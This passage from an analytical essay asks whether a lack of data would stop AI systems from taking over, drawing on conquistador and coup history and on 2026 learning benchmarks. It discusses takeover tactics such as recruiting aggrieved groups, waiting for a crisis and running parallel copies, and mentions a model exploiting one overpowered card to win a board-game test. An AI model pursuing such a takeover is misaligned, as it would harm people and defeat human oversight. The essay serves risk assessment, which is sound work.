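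Critics objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Another Macmillan chapter, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, gives it as much weight as military resources and strategy, since smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, the year the city fell. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even the loss of nine people in ten would only reduce the conquerors' disadvantage in numbers from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold. The second reply assumes that a state's strength falls in proportion to its population, but a state that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, and then it can hardly fight. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. The caveat seems worth keeping, at least for Mexico. It is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a patient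 AI can wait for a crisis.

The allies raise a different problem. If nearly the whole army was local, it is more accurate to say that a few hundred Spaniards joined a war between the empire's enemies and its rulers than that they defeated an empire. They also left most local rulers and systems of tribute in place, so at first the conquest mainly changed who was at the top. This makes the feat less remarkable but no less worrying, since an AI system could also look for people with a grievance to recruit. It would have to find out who hated whom and what each group wanted, and much of that is never written down. The conquistadors didn't know it when they landed either. They learned it during the campaign, partly from allies who had their own reasons for telling them.

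The choice of examples may also be biased towards success, since Cortés is much better known than any expedition that starved. When someone asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Adding Cortés and Pizarro to those parties gives a success rate of between 14 and 25 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that the Americas had no other empires of that size, so the parties that starved never had the chance to try conquering one. Counting only expeditions that reached a great empire would make the rate much higher, but it would then be based on just two cases.

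The most important question for the argument from missing data is whether these were first attempts at all. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning to their experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. If that is right, the conquests support the sceptic, because the side with relevant practice beat the side without it. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. The three conquests can't settle that, since nobody claims the Spaniards won by being more intelligent.

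### When practice helps

The value of experience depends on the kind of venture. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, asks when a professional's quick judgement deserves trust. Kahneman was a psychologist known for documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions. The situation must offer signs that have a stable connection with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

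Firefighting meets both conditions, because there are usually warning signs before a building collapses and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Long-term political forecasting doesn't even meet the first. The experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied over many years were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as uncertain but valid, because the best moves reliably improve the odds, though a good player or general can still lose.

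Practice can help only in fields where there are cues that predict outcomes. In other fields, a person's thousandth attempt is no better than the first, so an AI system with no data is at no disadvantage. Kahneman and Klein add that people who succeed by luck in these fields tend to become convinced of their own skill, so a long record of confident winners doesn't prove that any skill exists. But there is plenty to learn in war, so an AI system without experience would start well behind a veteran commander.

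A coup involves both kinds of problem. A plotter who has worked with a colonel for ten years has had a lot of feedback on how the colonel behaves under pressure, but almost none on how the country would respond to a new government. The plotter may not realise how different the two judgements are. Kahneman and Klein consider this unevenness normal among experts. An AI system would be at a real disadvantage in judging the colonel, but not in predicting the country's response a year later, because the plotter can't predict that either.

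Machines can have an advantage where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgements, mostly in medicine and psychology, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight, largely because they treat similar cases consistently. But building such a formula requires a set of similar cases with known outcomes, which a data-scarce task doesn't provide.

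The two conditions apply to intuition, but people and AI systems can also work things out step by step. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of one plan, imagined how it would unfold and changed it if they saw a problem. This kind of reasoning can make up for some missing experience, but it requires a fairly accurate idea of how fires, or people, behave.

### Applying human success rates to AI

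Human success rates are a fairly reliable standard for how well an AI system would have to do to be dangerous. Armed rebels have succeeded in about one attempt out of ten since 2010, and a system that did as well would clearly be dangerous. The rates are much less reliable as a forecast of how well an inexperienced system would do, because people's success comes partly from advantages that an AI system may not have.

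Coup plotters start inside the state, by definition in Powell and Thyne's data, which exclude 153 alleged coups that turned out to be fighting by rebels and 18 that involved foreign governments or mercenaries. A general who plans a coup already commands troops, knows which colleagues are discontented and has years of military training. For an AI system with no position in the state, the 8 per cent for recent armed campaigns may be a better guide than the 50 per cent for coups, though even rebels usually have the advantage of having grown up in the society they are fighting. An AI system's disadvantage would shrink if governments gave AI systems a large role in their ministries and armies. A human insider with an AI adviser would have all the usual advantages of a coup plotter from the start.

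Plotters also choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failure can mean prison, exile or death, so nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success. The 491 attempts since 1950 are spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), or roughly one attempt per 25 country-years. The 50 per cent success rate therefore applies to moments that well-informed people thought were favourable. An AI system could also wait for such a moment, unless its developer replaced it first, but recognising one takes political judgement, which the system is supposed to lack.

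A plotter also has the advantage of sharing a culture with the palace guards. They speak the same language and have similar ideas about whom a soldier should obey. Language models are less foreign to us than Cortés was to the Aztecs, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but text teaches much less about soldiers' loyalty than serving alongside them does.

The published rates probably also overstate how often people succeed at these things on a first attempt. Powell and Thyne found no evidence that 171 of the coups on earlier lists had happened, and checked whether such cases were concentrated in regions or periods with thin press coverage. They found no significant pattern, which is reassuring, but the check can't detect failed attempts that never reached any list. Gompers and colleagues' data leave out everyone who never raised venture capital.

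Finally, holding a presidential palace for a week is much easier than ruling for a decade. Seven days is a sensible cut-off for comparing coups, but takeover means lasting control, so the success rate of coups is at best an upper limit for takeovers.

### One success in many attempts

Low odds are less of a barrier to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

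1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 8 per cent success rate of recent armed campaigns, each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of failing. The chance that ten attempts all fail is therefore 0.92¹⁰, or 43 per cent, which leaves a 57 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
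| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 8% (recent armed campaigns) | 8% | 34% | 57% | 98% |
| 21% (first-time founders) | 21% | 69% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 50% (coups) | 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Independence means that one attempt's failure doesn't change the odds of the next. This is a poor assumption for attacks on people, because they notice failed attempts and can guard against more. If every failure alerts the defenders and they then prevent all further attempts, planning ten attempts gives the same 8 per cent chance of success as planning one. If only half of the failures alert them, the chance rises to 15 per cent, and if one in ten does, to 39 per cent. If each failure instead leads defenders to take precautions that halve the next attempt's chance, the total chance over ten attempts is about 15 per cent.

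Governments do take such precautions. According to Wikipedia's *Coup d'état*, rulers who fear a coup put relatives and members of loyal groups in key posts and divide the security forces into rival agencies, even though this makes their armies worse at fighting. Chenoweth notes that authoritarian governments have learned to infiltrate protest movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have broad support. These precautions don't always prevent further attempts, however. Countries that have had many coups are more likely to have another, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap.

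An AI system could try to avoid the problem by having many copies act at the same time, before anyone can react. But the copies would share their training and probably their blind spots. If the plan rests on a mistaken belief about how soldiers respond to orders, every copy will fail for the same reason. Attempts are closer to independent when different groups use different systems against different targets, especially if failures go unnoticed. Repetition therefore adds much more to the danger from small, hidden attacks than to the danger of takeover, where the first visible failure could lead people to shut down every copy.

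## How quickly current systems learn unfamiliar tasks

An AI system attempting something that has left few records would have to learn during use, unless somebody retrained it along the way. The conquistadors did much the same in Mexico, where they landed without knowing which groups hated each other and found out during the campaign. Tests published between March and July 2026 suggested that AI systems were very bad at this kind of learning. By that autumn, newer models were doing well on some of the same tests, and on one they learned faster than most people.

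Learning is harder to measure than skill. A model may score well because it already knew how to do the task. Its best score may also rise over many attempts by luck alone, as someone who keeps rolling a die eventually gets a six. To rule out prior knowledge, researchers look for tasks the model can't have seen in training and measure how much experience it needs to learn them. To rule out luck, they compare a well-practised model with the same model after little practice, or with one that loses its memory between attempts.

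### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI copes with novelty, described its latest one in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's own designers invented. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

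The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI system took (a) and how many a typical successful person took (h):

level score = (h/a)²

If a typical person finishes a level in 10 actions, an AI system that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, which penalises systems that try everything until something works. Official runs stop after five times the human number of actions, so a system that finishes a level scores at least 4 per cent on it. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, and later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer does not lower the score.

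In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Finishing just the first level of every game at human speed would have earned a higher score. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 55 private games with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own memory features. Astra could have scored 62.7 per cent even if it solved every game, by taking about 26 per cent more actions than people needed.

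The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning and compress the record when it gets too long. At the "low" reasoning setting, these features raised the score from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent. In the standard set-up, therefore, Astra mostly lacked a good record of its own reasoning, which its maker could supply without any extra examples of the games.

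Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of Astra reported the highest score from any effort setting, and quoted two Stanford researchers who criticised re-running tests under different conditions to get better numbers. This matters for the standard set-up, because scores across the six effort settings ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. In the other set-up the lowest score was 96.7 per cent, so the choice of setting made little difference.

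With the memory features, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

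Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact shorthand. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to what a careful experimenter does, and it explains why so few actions were enough. Patel's estimate of a millionfold gap between people and machines concerns the data used to train a model's weights, so it does not describe how Astra learned these games.

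Astra's thinking cost about $340 per game in its best run, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. The model was therefore efficient only in the number of moves it made, although the extra cost would matter little to an attacker if the alternative were a failed operation.

### Practice at an obscure board game

ARC-AGI-3 games take minutes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a longer test, EBR-bench, which uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised, needs little spatial reasoning and rewards long practice. The test covers the opening section, which takes an experienced player two to four hours. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the section 10 or 30 times and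 were encouraged to take notes, but only the final fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score. The maximum score was 21 objectives.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, which leaves time for 15 rounds a day. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with threats. They also tried few different decks, although a player might score twice as much with the best deck as with the worst.

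Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So besides the problem with their own notes, the models struggled to act on good advice from someone else. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that AI systems were still "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they had learned from.

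This result strongly supported the sceptics, but it held for only about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes what changed, including the test itself. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others achieved all 21 objectives. The players were few, and probably unrepresentative because they came from the personal and professional networks of the people who made the test.

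Epoch AI also began to measure learning separately from skill. In one run, a model gets ten playthroughs, and its score is the better of the last two. In another, it gets only two playthroughs, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately, and its score is the better of those. The difference between the scores is what the model gained from eight rounds of practice. Luck can't explain a consistent difference, because both runs have the same number of scored playthroughs. For people, Epoch AI had to compare the last two playthroughs with the first two, which may exaggerate their learning if they treated the early games as exploration.

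According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player had used the same strategy, but earlier models had played the card without finding that strategy. Epoch AI banned the card in September so that the test would measure more than whether a model had found one strategy, and confirmed that the ban made little difference to the scores of several other leading models.

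The ban makes sense for a test of all-round learning, but it may exclude the most important result for judging danger, because someone who wants to do harm may need only one neglected weakness. Astra's discovery isn't clear evidence of learning from practice, though, because every card's text was available from the start and the model may have worked out the trick by reading.

Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the first version of the test in July. It praised the game as a test but thought the set-up made it harder for models to learn. The models' notes contradicted one another and filled up with anecdotes, so the auditors suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect.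 The audit makes the July failures less conclusive, since a better set-up might have produced some learning, but it doesn't weaken the later gains, which the models made despite these obstacles.

Models learned little or nothing from practice in July but a good deal by the end of the year. At the time of the audit, the gain from practice was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained between two and three. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a newer analysis by Benjamin Ou, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain, unless the gain depended on the version of the experiment.

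Epoch AI found a similar jump in a popular video game. SpireClimb tests models on Slay the Spire, where players build a deck of cards while fighting their way up a tower, and on its sequel. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These figures compare one generation of models with the next, so they don't show that any model improved by playing, but they do show how much a model can do without millions of practice games. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that wins 90 per cent of games at the hardest setting, but only after playing about 13.8 million games in training.

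### Learning over twelve hours

Games are convenient tests, but few dangerous acts resemble them. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance, which owns TikTok, measured learning on 134 longer tasks, including scientific analysis, large software projects, office work and formal proofs. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. The models had at least 12 hours, and could run their own tests and submit work to a hidden grader throughout. The researchers recorded each model's best score so far, from 0 to 100.

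Progress on a single task was usually jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The average over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, and Smax is the ceiling it approaches. The model reaches half of Smax at time tmid, and β controls how abruptly it improves. For Claude Opus 4.8, the formula closely matches the published averages with Smax = 54.8, tmid = 0.81 hours and β = 1. After two hours, for example, it gives 54.8 / (1 + 0.81/2) = 39.0.

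| Hours | Published score | Score from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

Opus 4.8 therefore got halfway to its ceiling in about 49 minutes. If the same curve continued, another 12 hours would add less than two points, and more time would not take it much beyond 55 points out of 100. Curves of this shape still fitted well when the researchers ran some models for up to 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks. The extra playthroughs in EBR-bench also helped little. Both results suggest that a model soon learns what it can from a task, and that waiting for a better model may achieve more than giving the old one more time.

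Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the curve. They picture a task as a network of parts, where finishing one part makes its neighbours easier. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to do. If x is the share of the ceiling that the model has reached, its growth is proportional to x(1 − x). They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching, so progress follows the logarithm of time:

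dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the curve above. It fits the data only slightly better than three other S-shaped curves, with a typical error of 0.390 points compared with 0.398 to 0.404. The researchers also warn that the curve may not apply to tasks with strong bottlenecks. A plan that depends on one data-scarce step has such a bottleneck, so the smooth average is a poor guide to how it would go.

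The test records the best score so far, so the score can never fall, and some of the rise could be luck. To check, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept everything it had learned. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts with no memory of the previous ones, and only the best counted. It averaged 43.0 with continuous work and 36.1 with restarts. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the model learned from experience, although the comparison covered only one model and a small share of the tasks.

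*EdgeBench* claims that learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models did about equally badly at first, averaging 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. That gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), doubling about every 74 days. A trend line through the two best models at each date gave a doubling time of about three months.

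Models got much better at these tasks, but the claim is too broad. Even when two models have the same first score, the newer one may know more that becomes useful only later in the task. The measure is also points per hour, not points per attempt, so a model that writes code faster will seem to learn faster. The researchers can partly answer the concern about speed, because a larger share of the later models' submissions were improvements.

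The trend can't continue for long on this scale. Doubling every three months means a 16-fold increase in a year, so a model that already gains more than six points in two hours would have to gain more than 96 a year from now. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. The finding is better read as a rapid catch-up on 18 tasks than as a law for predicting when AI systems will be able to learn anything.

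### General learning or broader training

The model that mastered ARC-AGI-3 in September was trained differently from those that failed in March. It may be better at learning in general, or its developer may have trained it on so many games and puzzles that any new one is fairly familiar. The second explanation, transfer from similar tasks, would be more reassuring, because developers have no similar collection of coups to train a model on.

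High scores may partly reflect training on similar tasks. While testing Gemini 3 on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model used the correct code numbers for the colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC puzzles in training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could also generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, and a high score can't rule this out. In July, Epoch AI guessed that companies could improve their models' results on EBR-bench with focused training but hadn't made it a priority.

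Models' skills also failed to transfer in the spring, at least between formats. Models had made rapid progress on the foundation's earlier puzzles, which were static images, but scored almost nothing when games replaced them. Hand-made tools and strategies didn't transfer well either. One set raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another game.

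However, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so training on copies of the public games would not have been enough. Results also improved within a few months on tests that have little in common, which would be a strange coincidence if developers had prepared for each one separately. The gains on EBR-bench are the hardest to explain as stored knowledge, because the learning score is the difference between a model's results in its two-playthrough and ten-playthrough runs, and better training should help in both.

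A likely explanation combines the two. Training on many games, programs and puzzles may teach a model a general way to investigate: try something, write down the rule, predict what will happen next and check. That method would transfer to any task where the model can run quick tests, including many it has never seen. In that case, the July failures came more from lacking this method than from lacking knowledge of the game, and a developer could correct them without recordings of experts playing it. This would considerably weaken the argument from missing data for some tasks, but it gives much less reason to expect success on tasks where a test takes months or can happen only once.

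EdgeBench provides weak evidence for that limit. All five models scored highest on software, where records and automatic checks are plentiful. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 averaged 67.4 on software and 39.3 on games, but this comparison is rough because software and games use different scoring rules.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a more sceptical view from Julian Togelius and colleagues. Systems that learn by trial and error need to play millions or billions of games and may fail if only the colours change. Systems that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text but few sequences of moves and their results, and they play badly without elaborate tools for the specific game. Togelius and colleagues suggest that a truly general player should learn a new game in about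 the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, which they consider far beyond current systems.

The results from the autumn are hard to reconcile with the broad version of this argument. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, and its success didn't depend on tools built for those games. The results don't rule out a narrower version, because none of the benchmarks tests whether a model could learn any new commercial video game, with fast action and a detailed three-dimensional world, in tens of hours. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player to move and uses a simple grid, EBR-bench presents its game as text, and EdgeBench leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual.

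Togelius and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. That is plausible, but a system that can handle the game might still fail in the real world. Results on games are therefore less reassuring now than they were in the spring, but they don't prove that AI systems can cope with the real world.

### What the tests leave out

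Nearly all of these tests count as rich in data by the five questions used earlier to sort dangerous tasks. The models start with no records of anyone doing the task well, but they can produce their own quickly and at little risk. In one EdgeBench task, a model had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The grader scored each component separately, which helped the model identify its estimates of the source's motion as the main problem. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Someone trying to win over an army's officers couldn't make 197 unhelpful attempts and wouldn't get a separate score for each part of the conversation.

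EBR-bench also allows retries without penalty, since eight playthroughs don't count towards the score. The run with only two playthroughs better represents a data-scarce task, and a large gain from practice means that a model did much worse without it. First attempts can go very badly, as in EdgeBench's set of 18 tasks, where they scored about 7 points out of 100. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter because every action counts towards the score, but a wrong move there rarely has lasting consequences. A system that learns by trial and error can't use that method on a task where a wrong move sets off an alarm.

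The rules in these tests also stay the same. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Once Astra had worked out how a patrol moved, the patrol kept moving that way. But people change their behaviour when they notice that someone has learned to predict it, so a correct rule about them can quickly stop working.

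There isn't much competition in these tests either. StarSkirmish, a small independent test, is more competitive. It has language models spend an hour writing programs to play the strategy game StarCraft. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, found that the best predictor of a model's score was how much its program had practised against strong opponents. But Astra's programs won only 7 per cent of their games against three of the best programs that people had written. Those programs took far more than an hour to write, so this isn't a fair measure of Astra's limits. The opponents were also finished programs, and none of them was learning to beat Astra.

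Ordinary work is unpredictable in other ways, because the aim is often vague and much of the relevant information is known only to colleagues. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in which none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2, one of the three models that Ou had singled out for learning from practice at the board game.

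## Making discoveries from few experiments

An inventor can't test guesses as quickly or cheaply as a model playing a game can. This limit could stop an AI system from inventing something dangerous only if the invention needs more experiments than the system could run. The number needed depends partly on nature and partly on how well the experimenter chooses each test and reads the result.

### The falling apple

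Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral about AI, makes an extreme case for how much a mind could infer from very little data. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, and a human race with an average IQ of 140 works out that the flickers encode pictures of another universe. The pictures contain about four million bits each and arrive ten years apart. The physicists have to make a major change to their theory of that universe after the third picture, but they predict the fifth almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

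titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that the first few frames would indeed teach such a mind a lot. It might infer that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. After that, each new frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The video would even count against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because two falling apples don't visibly move together. To explain the fall by attraction, the system would have to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

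The apples attract each other far too weakly for a webcam to detect. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Averaging over many videos would not help, because the apples also change the airflow around each other in every video. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

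Much of this is aimed at a stronger claim than the one in the story, since a theory can be under consideration without being likely. Yudkowsky also accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At that rate, about 20 bits could be enough to pick one theory out of a million, and a single frame contains millions of bits. But a bit helps to choose between two theories only if their predictions about it differ. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict videos of an apple that differ by far less than a pixel, so no amount of this footage would favour one over the other. To choose between them, physicists needed to observe a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

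titotal seems right about what the apple could show, and the story itself gives some support. To escape from their isolation, its geniuses read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments that the aliens had done.

Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* defends a more plausible version of the idea. Ruthenis argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how the surroundings work, so someone who already knows that doesn't need it. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game. Likewise, engineers could build a working rocket on the first try if they had learned the relevant physics from small experiments that didn't involve rockets. Ruthenis concedes that this would usually cost far more than testing prototypes.

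One reader objected that nobody could play a particular pinball table expertly after seeing only a photograph, because its dents and worn bumpers affect the ball and no database lists them. But the reader thought a good learner wouldn't need thousands of games either. It could roll the ball over the whole surface from a few directions, hit each bumper at several angles and film the results. Ruthenis replied that the laws of physics, unlike the dents in one table, leave traces in almost all the data we already have. The two largely agreed that a few good measurements could replace most practice, but they still disagreed about whether existing data would be enough to design a new technology without any experiments. Another reader pointed out that the essay doesn't name any major technology developed that way.

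### Measuring the value of an experiment

Information theory gives a way to calculate how much a well-chosen test can save. Before running a test with two possible results, an experimenter can work out how much it is likely to reveal. If one result has probability p, the expected information in bits is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

Suppose a paint maker knows that exactly one of 1,024 additives is contaminated, and that any mixture containing it turns cloudy. If he tests the additives one at a time, the first test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, which is 0.011 bits by the formula. The search takes about 512 tests on average. If he instead tests a mixture of half the additives, it has an even chance of turning cloudy, so the test gives a full bit. Each later test can halve the remaining additives in the same way, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

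Errors make each test less informative. If the mixture gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time, a test that splits the suspects in half yields only 0.53 bits. The table shows roughly how many tests, on average, even a perfect experimenter would need to find the additive reliably.

| Wrong results | Bits per test | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
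| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

With a 40 per cent error rate, a better instrument would help far more than a cleverer experimenter. The example also makes the problem easier than it often is in science, because the paint maker has a complete list of possible causes. A scientist may not have thought of the right explanation, and would then be choosing among wrong ones even with a well-designed test.

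The speed of research depends on how many experiments someone can run, how much they learn from each result and how well they choose the next experiment. These factors multiply, so a system twice as good at all three would progress eight times as fast. "Sample efficiency" can refer to either learning from results or choosing experiments, which causes some confusion. Even if Patel is right that AI systems learn far less than people from each example, they could still be good at choosing experiments.

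### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Its eight new tasks covered problems such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

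Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

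The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but a comparison on the other seven gives almost the same figure. The comparison otherwise favoured the expert, because it set the model's average over several runs against the best human attempt. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

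Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

The way the two measures work can explain much of this difference. Progress slows during a run, as it did on EdgeBench, so a slightly better result near the end takes much more computing. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of computing adds 0.1. A model that finishes at 1.1 must have reached 1 in half the time. Its multiplier is 2, although its final result is only 10 per cent better. Early in a run, scores rise quickly, so even a much better score takes little extra computing. Results for five of the models follow this pattern.

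| Model | Final score (best expert = 1) | Compute multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| o3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

Between o1 and o3, the final score nearly doubled while the multiplier hardly changed. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by about 60 per cent and the multiplier grew eightfold. Steady improvement in results can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in efficiency once models get close to the experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the trend with smaller computing budgets, the recent doubling time became longer, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The models now need much less computing to match an expert, but the three-month doubling is weak evidence that they have begun to improve faster in general.

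The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models and found no component that was new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

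Extra thinking may replace some experiments. One version of Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments instead of waiting, and it often wrote down a prediction before seeing the result. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the difference could be due to chance. Accurate predictions save computing because there is no need to run a test whose result is already known. In a separate exercise using 1,173 past experiments, the best models' predictions closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

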